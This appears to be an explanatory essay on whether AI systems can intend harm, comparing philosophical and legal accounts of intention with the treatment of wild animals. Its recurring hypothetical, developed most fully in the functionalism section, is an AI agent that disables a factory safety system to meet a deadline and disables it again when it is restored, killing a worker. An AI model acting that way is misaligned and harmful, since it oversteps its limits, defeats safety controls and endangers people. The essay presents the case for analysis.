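# Can AI systems harm people intentionally? A comparison with humans and wild animals

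## What does it mean to harm someone intentionally?

To harm someone intentionally is to act in order to harm them, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Intentional harm usually counts as worse in ethics and law than accidental or careless harm. In English law, for example, intent helps distinguish murder from manslaughter. People developed these ideas to judge one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some cause damage that no human planned. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore begun to ask whether a machine can harm anyone intentionally, and whether the harm it does resembles that done by a person, a wild animal, or neither.

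Three hypothetical deaths help clarify what it means to harm someone intentionally. A man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply tank because he wants the family inside to die. A tiger kills a villager and eats the body. A factory's production run is assigned to an AI agent, a system that chooses and takes actions over many steps to complete a task, with little human direction. The agent has orders to finish the run by morning. When a safety system keeps stopping the line, the agent switches it off, and a press crushes a worker.

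The question "Did it intend harm?" combines three questions: whether the killer acted towards a goal, whether the harm was part of that goal, either as the aim or as a means, and whether the killer is to blame. For the poisoner, the answer to all three is yes, and because this is common in human cases, people seldom need to separate the questions when they talk about one another. The tiger hunts, and the villager's death is a step towards its meal, but hardly anyone thinks the tiger wicked. The factory agent also worked towards a goal, at least in a loose sense, and switching off the safety system served that goal. The worker's death did not, since the run would have finished just as well with nobody near the press. Whether blame makes sense for such a system is a separate question. An argument that a machine has goals therefore leaves the other two questions unanswered.

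### Acting for a reason

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe set the terms of the modern discussion in *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what caused the movement but gives no reason for making it. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like a spasm on the edge of sleep. It still applies if the person replies "for no particular reason".

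The poisoner above comes from Anscombe's main example. A man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so he works a pump, fills the tank of a house and poisons the people who live there. These are all true descriptions of one action. If he has never heard about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but poisons the people unintentionally. If he is out to kill, he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. Each purpose is the intention with which he does the thing before. On this account, to call an act intentional is to place it in an order of reasons, not to report an extra event inside the man at the moment he acts.

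Now suppose the man knows about the poison, bears the family no ill will, and keeps pumping because he is paid to. Asked why he is poisoning them, he replies that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, though she also asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by announcing them. By contrast, *Intention* (2009), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, concludes about much the same case that the man poisons the family intentionally, even though he does not intend to. The disagreement is partly about the word "intentionally". Both sides can accept that he is not pumping *in order to* poison anyone, and the clearest notion to use is this narrower one, in which intending a result means acting in order to bring it about.

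Anscombe denied that the link between an intention and an act is causal, but the American philosopher Donald Davidson thought it had to be. According to the papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind, and the attitude and belief together cause the act. The poisoner pumps because he wants the family dead and believes that pumping will kill them. The causal claim matters when someone has several reasons at once. If the poisoner is also paid to pump, he has two reasons to do it, and which one he acted on depends on which one caused him to pump.

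The causal account has a well-known problem. Someone might plan to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the plan might make him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. The intention has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Some consider the problem unsolvable, while others look for the answer in guidance, the continuing control that keeps a movement on course.

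Davidson himself found a second difficulty. A person can intend to review a book without having opened it, and in that case there is no action for the desire and belief to cause. He had expected intention for the future to be simple once he had explained intentional action. He later wrote that he had been wrong, and that intention for the future had come to seem the more basic notion.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman started from there. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry follows closely, an intention is a commitment to a plan. Suppose the poisoner decides on Monday to act on Friday. He does not reconsider every morning. He finds out where to get the poison and when the pump is unattended, and he turns down an invitation that would take him out of town on Friday. A desire alone does not commit him in this way, since people can want things that they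 know they cannot have together. A person's intentions have to fit with one another and with what the person believes, and the person has to take the steps needed to carry them out. The account fits sudden acts less well. A man who hits out in a temper has planned nothing, and it is not obvious that the blow requires an intention of Bratman's kind.

Anscombe identifies intention by the reasons an agent could give, Davidson by the causes of the act, and Bratman by persistence and planning. The three nearly always occur together in healthy adults, but a machine may have some without the others.

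### Ends, means and side effects

A person intends harm when it is either the goal of their plan or a means to that goal. A poisoner moved by revenge wants the deaths for their own sake. An heir who poisons his family to inherit the house may regret that they have to die, but his plan requires their deaths. A man who pumps the poisoned water into their house only for his wages expects the deaths but doesn't act to bring them about, so for him they are a foreseen side effect. A rough test is to imagine that the family survives. The heir's plan would then have failed, giving him a reason to try again, while the hired man would still have earned his wages.

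A person can intend something without liking it or thinking it probable. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives legal examples of both. A dental patient may dread an extraction and still intend it for the sake of their teeth. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss still intends the killing if he hits. In a 1960 English case, a man named Smith bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official because the bribe was his means of exposing it.

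Moral philosophers use the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the usual example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn what the first pilot does and may permit what the second does.

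The doctrine of double effect excuses an unintended harm only if the good at stake is large enough to justify it and the agent tries to keep the harm small. A doctor could not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and defend it by saying the death was foreseen but not intended. People often misread the doctrine as a general excuse for whatever a person did not intend, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists such misreadings. Intended harm is also not always wrong, since a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life deliberately damages the patient's body. Whether someone intended a harm therefore doesn't settle whether they are to blame for it, and the hired man at the pump is surely to blame, whatever one decides about his intentions.

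It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Suppose somebody shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to shield the others. He might protest that he needed only the soldier's body in the way, and that the injury was a by-product. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that we would certainly call the harm intended. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victim in something in order to further his own purpose through that involvement. The shove meets this test, which doesn't require the harm itself to be useful. The factory case does not meet it, because the agent made no use of the worker.

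Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. For example, if a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman, many people will say he intended the death if he did it to spare a rare wildflower, but merely foresaw it if he did it to save five others, even though the workman plays the same part in both cases. When onlookers call a harm intentional, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it, because their disapproval may have influenced their judgment.

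### The four mental states of criminal law

Criminal lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The most orderly scheme for classifying these mental states is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Code as a template for US legislatures. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counted twenty-five states whose provisions on the subject show its influence. The Code has four grades, which different versions of one case can illustrate. In each version, a factory manager switches off the sensor that stops a press when somebody reaches in, and the press kills a worker.

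She acts *purposely* if the worker's death is her conscious object, even if it is only a means to something else, such as stopping him from reporting her for theft.

She acts *knowingly* if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause the death. For example, she sees on a screen that the worker is inside the press clearing a jam, but she restarts the line because the order is late. She does this even though she would be glad if he got out alive.

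*Recklessness* is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Nobody is in the press when she switches off the sensor, but an engineer has told her that workers reach in several times a shift and that one of them will eventually be killed without it. She decides to take the risk. *Negligence* does not require awareness of the risk. Suppose instead that she has never asked what the sensor is for, although the manual is on her desk. She is negligent because she should have known of the danger. The Code requires a gross deviation from proper conduct for both grades.

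If the sensor had a hidden fault she could not have discovered, and she had no reason to expect trouble, she fits none of the four and commits no crime, except for offences that require no mental state. The worker dies in every version, and the versions differ only in what she wanted, what she knew and what she ought to have known.

The grades are nested, so proof of purpose also satisfies a law that requires only knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a law doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, one state's version of the Code's rules, uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely". The manager who restarted the line with the worker in view killed him knowingly but not purposely, so in the Code's terms she did not kill him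 intentionally.

In English law, a jury can find that a person intended a harm he did not want. In *R v. Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered the case of a father who had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Law Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter, because talk of risk blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Under the direction they approved, a jury may not find the necessary intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some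 unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, said the effect was that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended one. The direction itself is a little weaker, since it only sets out when jurors may *not* find intent and otherwise leaves the decision to them on all the evidence.

Juries need this test only where the death was not the defendant's aim. It covers the man who blows up an airliner to claim insurance on it, with no wish to kill the passengers. But if his bomb is unreliable, the deaths are far from certain when he plants it. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed asking what the defendant knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose, and Ashton treats that as the better formula. It covers the man with the unreliable bomb because he knows the passengers will die if it goes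 off.

American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, draws nearly the same line. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington considered whether a five-year-old boy, Brian Dailey, had committed battery, the intentional infliction of harmful contact. In the version of events that the trial court accepted, Brian moved a lawn chair and sat in it, saw that Ruth Garratt was about to sit where it had been, and tried too late to push it back under her. She broke her hip and sued. The trial judge found that Brian had meant neither harm nor a prank, and dismissed the claim. The higher court sent the case back to determine whether Brian had known "with substantial certainty" that she would try to sit there. If he had, that knowledge was enough for intent, whatever his motives. Awareness of even a very grave risk would have made him negligent or reckless, but would not have counted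 as intent. The Restatement (Third), the current American summary of tort law, keeps this rule, according to the Washburn Law Journal (2019).

So the manager who saw the worker on her screen can have intended his death under English murder law and American battery law without having acted "intentionally" under the *Model Penal Code*. Lord Steyn remarked that even within criminal law, intent need not mean precisely the same thing in every context. Whether a machine intended harm "in the legal sense" therefore depends on which law is meant, and for what purpose.

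### Evidence of intent, and companies

Nobody can observe an intention directly. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to look, and had to infer his intention from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. US courts do the same. In Brian Dailey's case, the judges expected the trial court to infer the boy's intent from what he knew.

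Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool courts use to allocate responsibility, and was never a report on inner mental states. Contract law supports this view. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Murder fits the view less well. In 1960 the House of Lords allowed courts to treat a defendant as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Since then, as Lord Steyn put it in *Woollin*, the question has been what was in the mind of the accused. The prosecution must still prove a state of mind, even if jurors can only infer it from conduct.

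Companies are better evidence for the functional view. A company has no mind, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require a mental state. The *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant, and courts use attribution, a legal rule that counts one actor's conduct or mental state as another's. If a factory manager knew something, for example, a court can treat the company that owns the factory as having known it too. Gervais and Nay add that courts can combine what several employees knew when no single employee knew all of it. Corporate intent therefore shows that the law can treat a defendant as having intended something even if the defendant has no mind. But the knowledge that courts attribute to a company came from people who worked there, so corporate intent does not show that mindless things form intentions. When an AI agent does something that nobody foresaw,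 there may be no such knowledge to attribute.

### AI agents, moral agents and legal persons

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, a learning procedure adjusts those numbers over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. Programmers do not write the model's behaviour as rules. Further training makes some kinds of output more likely, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or attempts that complete a task. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output can run a program, send a message or operate equipment, and by feeding the results back to it so that it can choose each next step until the task is done. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides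 agency into seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. By that measure, a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. Humans still set most of the end goals of AI agents, but the agents work out the sub-goals, which could include one that no human stated, such as "switch off the safety system".

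Calling something an "agent" in this engineering sense does not imply that it is responsible for what it does. A *moral agent* is a being that can be held responsible for its actions. A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. A *legal person* is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. An ordinary adult is all three. A newborn baby is a moral patient and a legal person, but not a moral agent. A company is a legal person, and philosophers dispute whether it is also a moral agent or moral patient. The boundaries can be unclear. A court could order Brian Dailey to pay damages at an age when few people would hold a child fully responsible for anything. AI systems are not legal persons at present, and whether they could be moral agents or moral patients is disputed. The tiger's status is more settled, since on most modern views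 it is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

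## How do ethics and law treat wild animals that hurt people?

A tiger stalking a villager creeps closer while his back is turned, freezes if he looks round and changes course if he moves, so it is plainly acting towards a goal. Anscombe thought animals could have intentions, and gave the example of a cat stalking a bird, which has an intention but no way of expressing it. Davidson disagreed, because he thought that a creature without language cannot have beliefs. R. G. Frey, one of the philosophers introduced in the anthology chapter *Introduction to Part One*, took a similar view of desires. If both were right, the tiger would have neither the beliefs nor the desires that Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires. But something in the tiger has to explain why it freezes when the man turns round, and it is hard to find a better explanation than that it wants to catch him and has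 noticed that he might see it.

Even if the tiger intended to kill the villager, it is not to blame. The American philosopher Tom Regan gave the standard explanation in a 1983 book, which the same anthology excerpts. For Regan, a moral agent can use impartial moral principles to decide what it ought to do, and can then freely choose whether to do it. This ability makes it fair to hold the agent to account. Regan uses "moral patient" more narrowly than many writers, only for a being that cannot do wrong. Such a being may have beliefs, desires and a sense of its own future, and it may act intentionally, but it cannot formulate a moral principle or weigh one against its appetite. The tiger therefore could not have spared the villager *because* killing him would be wrong. It may cause terrible suffering, but for Regan it has done nothing wrong, just as a small child who hurts a playmate has done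 nothing wrong.

### Could an animal act for a moral reason?

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks some animals belong between Regan's two categories, beings that apply moral principles and beings that can do neither right nor wrong. In his book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he calls these animals moral subjects, meaning that they act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do. Pierce's review, also titled *Can Animals Be Moral?*, explains that this lets Rowlands credit animals with moral behaviour without having to hold them responsible for their choices. In an IAI interview, *Animal Morality*, Rowlands said that it does not make sense to hold animals responsible, and called the old practice of putting them on trial silly.

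One of Rowlands's examples is a dog in Chile that wove through traffic on a busy road and dragged an injured dog to safety. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reconstructs the argument. It was enough that the other dog's distress moved the rescuer, and that this emotion is appropriate only if some moral claim is true, such as "this creature's distress is bad". The rescuer did not need to think "this is bad". Rowlands says that the emotion "tracks" the claim, even though the dog could never entertain it. For Rowlands, an animal whose emotions reliably respond to good and bad features of a situation is a moral subject. To be a moral agent, it would also have to understand what it was doing and how to evaluate the consequences, and he thinks that animals have at most a trace of that understanding.

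Rowlands argues that a motive can be good or bad whether or not its owner controls it, and that control matters only for praise and blame. The usual opposing view is that a motive counts as moral only if its owner can reflect on it and so control it. Rowlands thinks reflection raises the same problem. If a dog can't control its feelings, a person might equally be unable to control the reflections that are supposed to control their feelings.

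Delon objects that it is hard to lower the standard for moral motives without also lowering the standard for responsibility. On one prominent theory, people are responsible for an act if it expresses goodwill, ill will or a lack of concern for others, whether or not they recognise it as right or wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck still deserves praise, because he acts out of concern for Jim as a friend and a person. By that standard, a dog moved by another dog's distress also deserves some praise, which makes it responsible. If the dog's concern is too limited to deserve praise, it is unclear why its motive should count as moral. Delon acknowledges that this argument will persuade only people who find this theory of responsibility plausible.

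Rowlands argues for judging motives separately from blame, and his best example is the two ten-year-old English boys who abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil, although they were too young to be responsible. Delon answers that a court did convict them. Adults also have a reason to judge children's motives before the children are fully responsible, because such judgments are part of how children become moral agents, but this reason does not apply to a tiger.

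Other critics disagree with Rowlands about whether animals act for moral reasons and whether they are responsible for what they do. Nomy Arpaly doubts that a dog can grasp even friendship, so she denies that it responds to moral reasons, though it may come close. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, thinks that the animals Rowlands describes respond to moral reasons but do not act *for* them. She also thinks he is wrong to deny animals responsibility, because he ties it to a moral autonomy that is only an ideal even for humans. Asia Ferrin and Dorna Behdadi argue that some animals are answerable to one another. Dogs at play, for example, follow rules and respond when a partner breaks them. But a tiger and a villager share no such practice, and Ferrin accepts that people may be unable to hold other species responsible.

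Even the more generous of these views therefore give the villagers little reason to blame the tiger. Delon concludes that people may judge an animal's character, for instance by calling a dog brave, but should not hold it accountable for its conduct. A hunting tiger reveals little character to judge, because it is acting from hunger. Orcas that torment baby seals and chimpanzees that kill infants are harder cases, because their behaviour looks more like cruelty.

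### Animals on trial

European courts once treated animals as culprits. The best-known collection of cases is Evans's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). One list he reports has 144 prosecutions between 824 and 1845, including 122 from the fifteenth to the seventeenth centuries. Evans thought most cases had left no record. He also adopted the legal historian Karl von Amira's distinction between secular and church proceedings. Secular courts punished individual pigs, bulls and horses for killing people, usually by hanging. Because nobody could arrest rats, locusts and weevils, church courts cursed or banished them to protect the crops, so only the secular cases look like punishment for a crime.

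The most famous defendant is a sow from Falaise in Normandy. She had eaten the face of a three-month-old baby in his crib, and he died. On 9 January 1386 the hangman signed a receipt for ten sous and ten deniers for dragging and hanging her, plus ten sous for a new glove. This receipt is the only primary source, according to *1386* (2013), on the history site Executed Today. Evans writes that the executioner first maimed the sow to match the child's injuries, and that she wore a man's clothes, but *1386* reports the historian Paul Friedland's finding that later writers made up the costume and other details. Friedland thinks they were trying to make sense of the hanging by turning it into a lesson that could deter others.

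Other records show that the courts took procedure seriously. In 1379, three sows at Saint-Marcel-le-Jeussey killed a swineherd's son, and the court condemned two whole herds as accomplices because they had rushed to the scene. The Duke of Burgundy pardoned all but the three sows. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, consulted the account books, partly because she considers Evans a dubious source at times. She found that a Norman prison kept one pig for 146 days in 1349 at two deniers a day, the same rate it charged for a man suspected of stealing cloth. The clerks also tended to call the animals' killings "murder", which in French customary law meant a deliberate or premeditated killing, rather than "homicide", which meant a killing in the heat of the moment.

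The word "murder" in a receipt is weak evidence that people believed the pigs had planned the killings, since a clerk accounting for a hangman's fee had good reason to use the standard formula. Some jurists of the time clearly did not believe it. Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote in 1283 that animals know nothing of good and evil and have no malicious intent, and he condemned the trials. But in 1750 a court near Paris sentenced a man to death for bestiality and acquitted the donkey. A prior and leading villagers had signed a certificate of her good character, and the court ruled that she had not taken part of her own free will.

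Historians disagree about what the trials were for, though some of their explanations are compatible. Account books record the costs of the hangings better than the motives. Evans attributed the trials to a childish urge to punish irrational creatures and a fear that demons would haunt a place where a killing went unpunished. Beaumanoir suspected that lords wanted the profits, but that fits badly with the expense. One executioner travelled nearly eighty kilometres to hang a pig, and some towns repaired or built gallows. Esther Cohen, writing in 1986, stressed folklore and the growing ambition of the courts. MacGregor argues that legal procedure gave a shaken community a familiar way to deal with a horrifying death, and that it blurred the line between humans and animals. The historian Sven Gins, consulted in 2026 for Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*,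 concludes nearly the opposite, that the trials reasserted human superiority. He also notes that medieval pigs were closer to wild boar than to modern farm pigs, which made them dangerous to small children.

The courts sometimes punished an animal's owners too. In 1499, after a pig killed a child near Chartres, the court sentenced the pig to hang and fined its owners eighteen francs for negligence, because the child had been in their care.

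English law dealt with fatal accidents differently. An animal or object that caused a person's death became a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown. A coroner's jury decided what it was worth. The rule covered both an ox that gored someone and a cart that ran someone over, so it can't have depended on a belief that the ox meant to kill. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, thought deodands began as a way to atone for the souls of people who died suddenly, a theory that Evans rejected. Juries often set low values until the railways came. After a train hit a landslip at Sonning in 1841 and several passengers died, the jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and gave the families of people killed through another's fault a right to sue for compensation.

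### Who pays for a bite?

In modern law, responsibility mostly depends on who kept the animal, an approach that goes back to Roman law. In *Friends, Romans, I'm not here to praise my rhino*, Bracher describes two Roman legal actions that did not require proof of negligence. One was against anyone who kept wild beasts near a public road, and the other was against the owner of a domestic animal that did harm by behaving "contrary to its nature".

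English judges developed a similar division. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a pet monkey had bitten a woman, and the court held that someone who kept an animal he knew to be dangerous was liable for the harm it did, however carefully he secured it. Courts came to presume that knowledge for some species. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), Mr Justice Brett explained that the owner of a tiger was liable without evidence that he knew it was dangerous, but the victim of an animal that was "not habitually ferocious", such as a dog, had to show that its owner had notice that it tended to bite people.

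This made it important whether a species was classed as wild or domestic. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *McQuaker v. Goddard* records the claim of a man bitten by a camel, who argued that its keeper knew it was inclined to bite and that camels are wild animals, at least in England. He lost in 1940, when the Court of Appeal classed camels as domestic. Parliament later replaced the judges' test with the *Animals Act 1971*, under which camels now count as a dangerous species. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* quotes the Act's definition, under which a dangerous species is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or are likely to cause severe damage if they cause any.

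In American law too, section 507 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes the possessor of a wild animal liable even if he took the utmost care, provided the harm results from a dangerous tendency that is typical of such animals or that he had reason to know about. Section 22 of the Restatement (Third) keeps strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of fault) for animals that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016), which considers applying these rules to AI systems, compares a pet wolf with a Chihuahua. The wolf's owner must pay if it kills a neighbour's chickens, even if the wolf had always been tame, but if the Chihuahua kills them, the neighbour may get nothing without evidence that the dog had been violent before.

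To see how the rules differ, suppose that an animal bites a walker on a public footpath and she loses two fingers.

Under England's Animals Act 1971, a person bitten by a wolf that escaped from a private collection has to show that the wolf bit her and that the defendant was its keeper. The keeper can't defend himself by proving that the fence was sound or that the wolf had been gentle for ten years. He remains the keeper after the escape until someone else becomes one. He has a defence if the injury was entirely the victim's own fault, for example because she put her hand in the wolf's mouth.

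The Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001) sets out three conditions that someone bitten by a neighbour's Alsatian must meet to hold its keeper liable without proving negligence. First, the damage must be of a kind that the dog was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the dog caused it. A bite from a large dog should qualify. Second, that likelihood must come from a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances, such as the aggression of a bitch with puppies. Third, the keeper must have known about that characteristic. If the dog had never shown any sign of aggression, the victim will probably have to prove negligence. In many US states, dog-bite statutes would make the owner liable even for a first bite.

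The second condition has caused the most trouble. In *Mirvahedy*, horses panicked, broke out of their field and ran into a car on a main road. In 2003 the House of Lords upheld the keepers' liability by three votes to two, even though they had not been negligent, because horses behave like that when badly frightened. A claim can still fail if the keeper lacked knowledge. *The cow as a wild animal*, in Litigation Letter, describes a case in which a cow separated from her calf escaped on to a road and a passenger died in the collision. The judge did not hold the keeper strictly liable, because the keeper had not known of the relevant characteristics.

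If a wild wolf bites a walker, she normally has nobody to sue, because the wolf has no keeper. Smith's *Liability under the Animals Act 1971* explains that a keeper is someone who owns or possesses the animal, or the head of a household where someone under sixteen owns or possesses it. Nobody owns a wolf merely because it crosses their land. Even a captured wild animal generally stops being property once it regains its natural liberty with no intention of returning, a rule the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court applied to bees in *Leslie Williams v Gabriel Murraine*. The walker might still have a claim against somebody who was careless, such as a park authority that knew the wolf had been approaching people and put up no warning.

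An injured person never has to prove what the animal wanted. According to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, a keeper can be liable even if an elephant merely stumbles into somebody. A human's intention can matter, though. Someone who sets his dog on another person commits battery himself, using the dog as the means, according to the same chapter.

### Killing as protection

People still kill animals that have killed someone, sometimes by court order. Executed Today compares hearings about dangerous dogs to trials, but these hearings are meant to protect the public rather than punish the dog. Punishment is for a past wrong, so it requires a wrongdoer. Whether to kill an animal for protection depends on the danger it still poses and on whether anything less drastic would remove that danger. English courts, for instance, do not have to order the killing of a dog that has injured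 someone if they are satisfied that it would not endanger the public, perhaps because its owner will keep it muzzled. In India, where most wild tigers live, an official can authorise the killing of a tiger that has become dangerous to human life only if nobody can capture, tranquillise or move it. The tiger's past attacks count as evidence of what it is likely to do next.

That fits Regan's view, which allows force against a moral patient in self-defence or in defence of others. Since the tiger has done no wrong, it has not forfeited anything, and only the danger it poses can justify the force. In an article for the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Regan adds that such animals have the same right to respectful treatment as moral agents. Carl Cohen denies that animals have moral rights at all. Peter Singer argues from interests, and would weigh the tiger's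 interest in living against the interests of the people it threatens. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka hold that conscious animals have rights that others may not override for the greater good, which makes it harder to justify killing a tiger merely because the villagers would be better off without it. Regan and Singer could both accept killing a tiger that is about to attack a child, but neither could easily defend dragging the Falaise sow to the gallows, since a quick death would have made the town's children just as safe.

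## Can an AI system intend anything?

We have two reasons to think that the tiger intended to catch the villager. Its behaviour is hard to explain otherwise, and it has eyes, nerves and a brain much like a person's. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) gave these as the reasons why people find it natural to credit apes and dogs with mental states. Only the first reason can apply to an AI agent. We can explain quite well why the factory agent switched off the safety system by saying that it wanted to finish the run and the system kept stopping the line, but the agent has no brain. Philosophers who disagree about machine intention mostly disagree about whether a good explanation of this kind is enough for intention.

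Much of the argument concerns *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief that the press is empty is about the press, and so is a warning sign beside it. An intention also has to be about something, because it is always an intention to do a particular thing, so a machine has no intentions if nothing inside it is about anything.

### Predicting a machine by its goals

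The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to guess by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits. The paper treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program really is. Dennett made a stronger claim, quoted in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. On that view, if attributing beliefs and goals to an AI agent is the best way to predict it, there is no further question of whether it really has them.

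*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar premise. When a language model coins a name for something new, beliefs, desires and intentions explain the behaviour more easily than its implementation details do. Anyone who thinks Dennett's kind of view might be right should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions, though someone who rejects the view outright has no reason to change their mind.

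The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes beliefs and goals to too many things. People say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, but as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan remarks in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. Searle thought that if having a mind depended on the observer, an observer could decide that people have no minds and that hurricanes do. Dennett answered, in a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. If they did not also see people as having beliefs and goals, they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour. The watch shows no such pattern, or so little of one that describing its mechanism leaves nothing out.

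An observer who knows nothing about a particular animal can still guess that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that there is no comparable list for language models, and that researchers dispute whether they have drives at all. A chatbot may also contradict itself, and if all it does is talk, it is unclear which statement to take as its belief. An agent with tools leaves better evidence because observers can also see what it does, such as whether the factory agent switches the safety system off, whatever it has written about safety.

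### What an intention does

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, regardless of what it is made of, just as anything that keeps time is a clock. Bratman's account of planning describes what intentions do, so functionalists can look for the same functions in a machine. According to the summary of his account in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agent that intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out conflicting plans, and keeps track of whether the attempt is working.

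Suppose the factory agent's plan contains the step "switch off the safety system". The agent looks for the right setting, cancels a maintenance job that would turn the system back on, and checks that the line is moving. When another program restores the system, the agent finds a second way to disable it. Something in the agent then plays every role that Bratman requires of an intention to switch off the system, but nothing in it plays those roles for the worker's death, which was only a side effect.

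*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a functionalist case that *language agents* can have beliefs and desires. These agents store their beliefs and plans as English sentences and consult them when deciding what to do. Designers built these sentences to work roughly as people ordinarily suppose beliefs and desires to work, so ordinary functionalism implies almost directly that the agents can have both. Psychofunctionalism is stricter and defines mental states by the roles that scientific psychology gives them. A psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs or desires because they work so differently from humans inside. But a rule that strict could also exclude an intelligent alien with an unfamiliar kind of brain, and even Searle was willing to grant that such an alien has a mind. The argument from ordinary functionalism also has a gap, because a sentence in a file is a goal only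 if it steers what the agent does, and an agent could write out a plan and then ignore it.

The philosopher Christian List reached a similar view by considering companies. Economists explain what a firm does by its goals and information, and List argues that they could not explain it properly otherwise. If explaining something requires attributing a certain property to it, that is a provisional reason to believe it has that property, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in gravity. List therefore treats a good explanation in terms of goals as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treated it as the definition. List holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks sophisticated AI systems can meet these conditions, and he describes companies as AI systems that run on people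 instead of electronics.

The comparison has the same weakness as corporate intent in law, since a company's members already have minds and an AI system has no members. List allows that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, but replies that a different mechanism could enable a machine to respond to them. Human beings are better evidence than companies that an agent can arise from parts that have no goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's observation that a person is made up of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism.

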